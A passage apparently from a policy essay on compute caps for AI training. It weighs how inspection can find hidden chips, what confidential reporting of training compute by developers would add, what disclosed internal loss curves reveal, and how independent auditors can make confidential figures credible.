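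Each improvement in inspection adds a fixed amount of time. Finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips adds 2.1 years if progress is threefold a year, and 5.7 years if it is 1.5-fold. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved training run from on-site inspectors to getting a plane off a runway unnoticed by air-traffic control. The comparison fits a declared data centre, but inspectors can't visit a site they don't know exists. By ChinaTalk's middle estimate, the chips smuggled into China would fill about 45 of the largest hidden clusters in the table.

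Slowing the spread of algorithms would make the limit last longer than better inspection could, but it conflicts with Plan A's proposal to publish all research. Publication lets governments and outside scientists anticipate developments, but it also gives covert projects methods they would otherwise have to invent or steal.

### Buying better information

Governments could also try to reduce the uncertainty, for example by making developers report their training compute and test results in confidence. Some of the uncertainty in the illustrative model comes from not knowing how much compute existing AI models took. If that part has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude and is independent of the rest, removing it would reduce the total standard deviation from 1 order of magnitude to 0.87, and the chance that a cap of 10^26 was too high from 16% to 12%. Most of the uncertainty would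 remain, because no company knows how much compute it will take to build an ability that no model has yet.

The reports might also change the median estimate of the requirement. Nesov had to cut his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series by a factor of four after Anthropic's disclosure. If reports lowered the median by the same factor, the chance that the cap was too high would double from 16% to 32%. Officials would have to lower the cap to about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to bring the chance back to 16%, so the new information would improve safety only if they had the power to change the cap.

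Published figures have already shown that anyone who judged the frontier by released models was underestimating it. Anthropic's loss curve includes three unreleased internal models. According to 机器之心, the one from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. The November internal model reached 0.225 and scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

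Companies that publish such figures help their competitors. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. How much a disclosure helps others depends on what it reveals. A rival can learn from a loss curve that better pretraining is possible, but not how to do it. A compute total can be more useful to a small developer or a covert project, which can use it to estimate what a frontier model might cost. At about $140 million, 10^26 FLOP is affordable for many governments and companies that could never match Anthropic's total spending.

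Confidential reports would avoid much of this drawback. A regulator could collect parameter counts, training tokens and number formats, which Nesov had to guess, and publish only totals for the whole industry. It could also report each year how much less compute developers needed to reach a fixed score, which it would need to know to revise a cap. But the public would have to trust the regulator's arithmetic, a leak would give rivals all the collected data at once, and other governments might not believe conclusions they couldn't check.

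Independent auditors can make confidential figures more credible. METR could publish its main conclusions even after Anthropic's redactions. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. With access similar to employees', these evaluators could test internal models before release, when the models are already speeding up research.

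Developers could publish some useful figures while revealing little about their methods. Mowshowitz wants every leading developer to publish its models' loss. He thinks the numbers needn't be comparable between companies at first, because the change from one model to the next within a family matters most. Davidson asks for measurements of algorithmic efficiency that separate better methods from larger training runs. With several years of such data, officials could lower a cap as fast as requirements were falling, instead of assuming they fall threefold a year.
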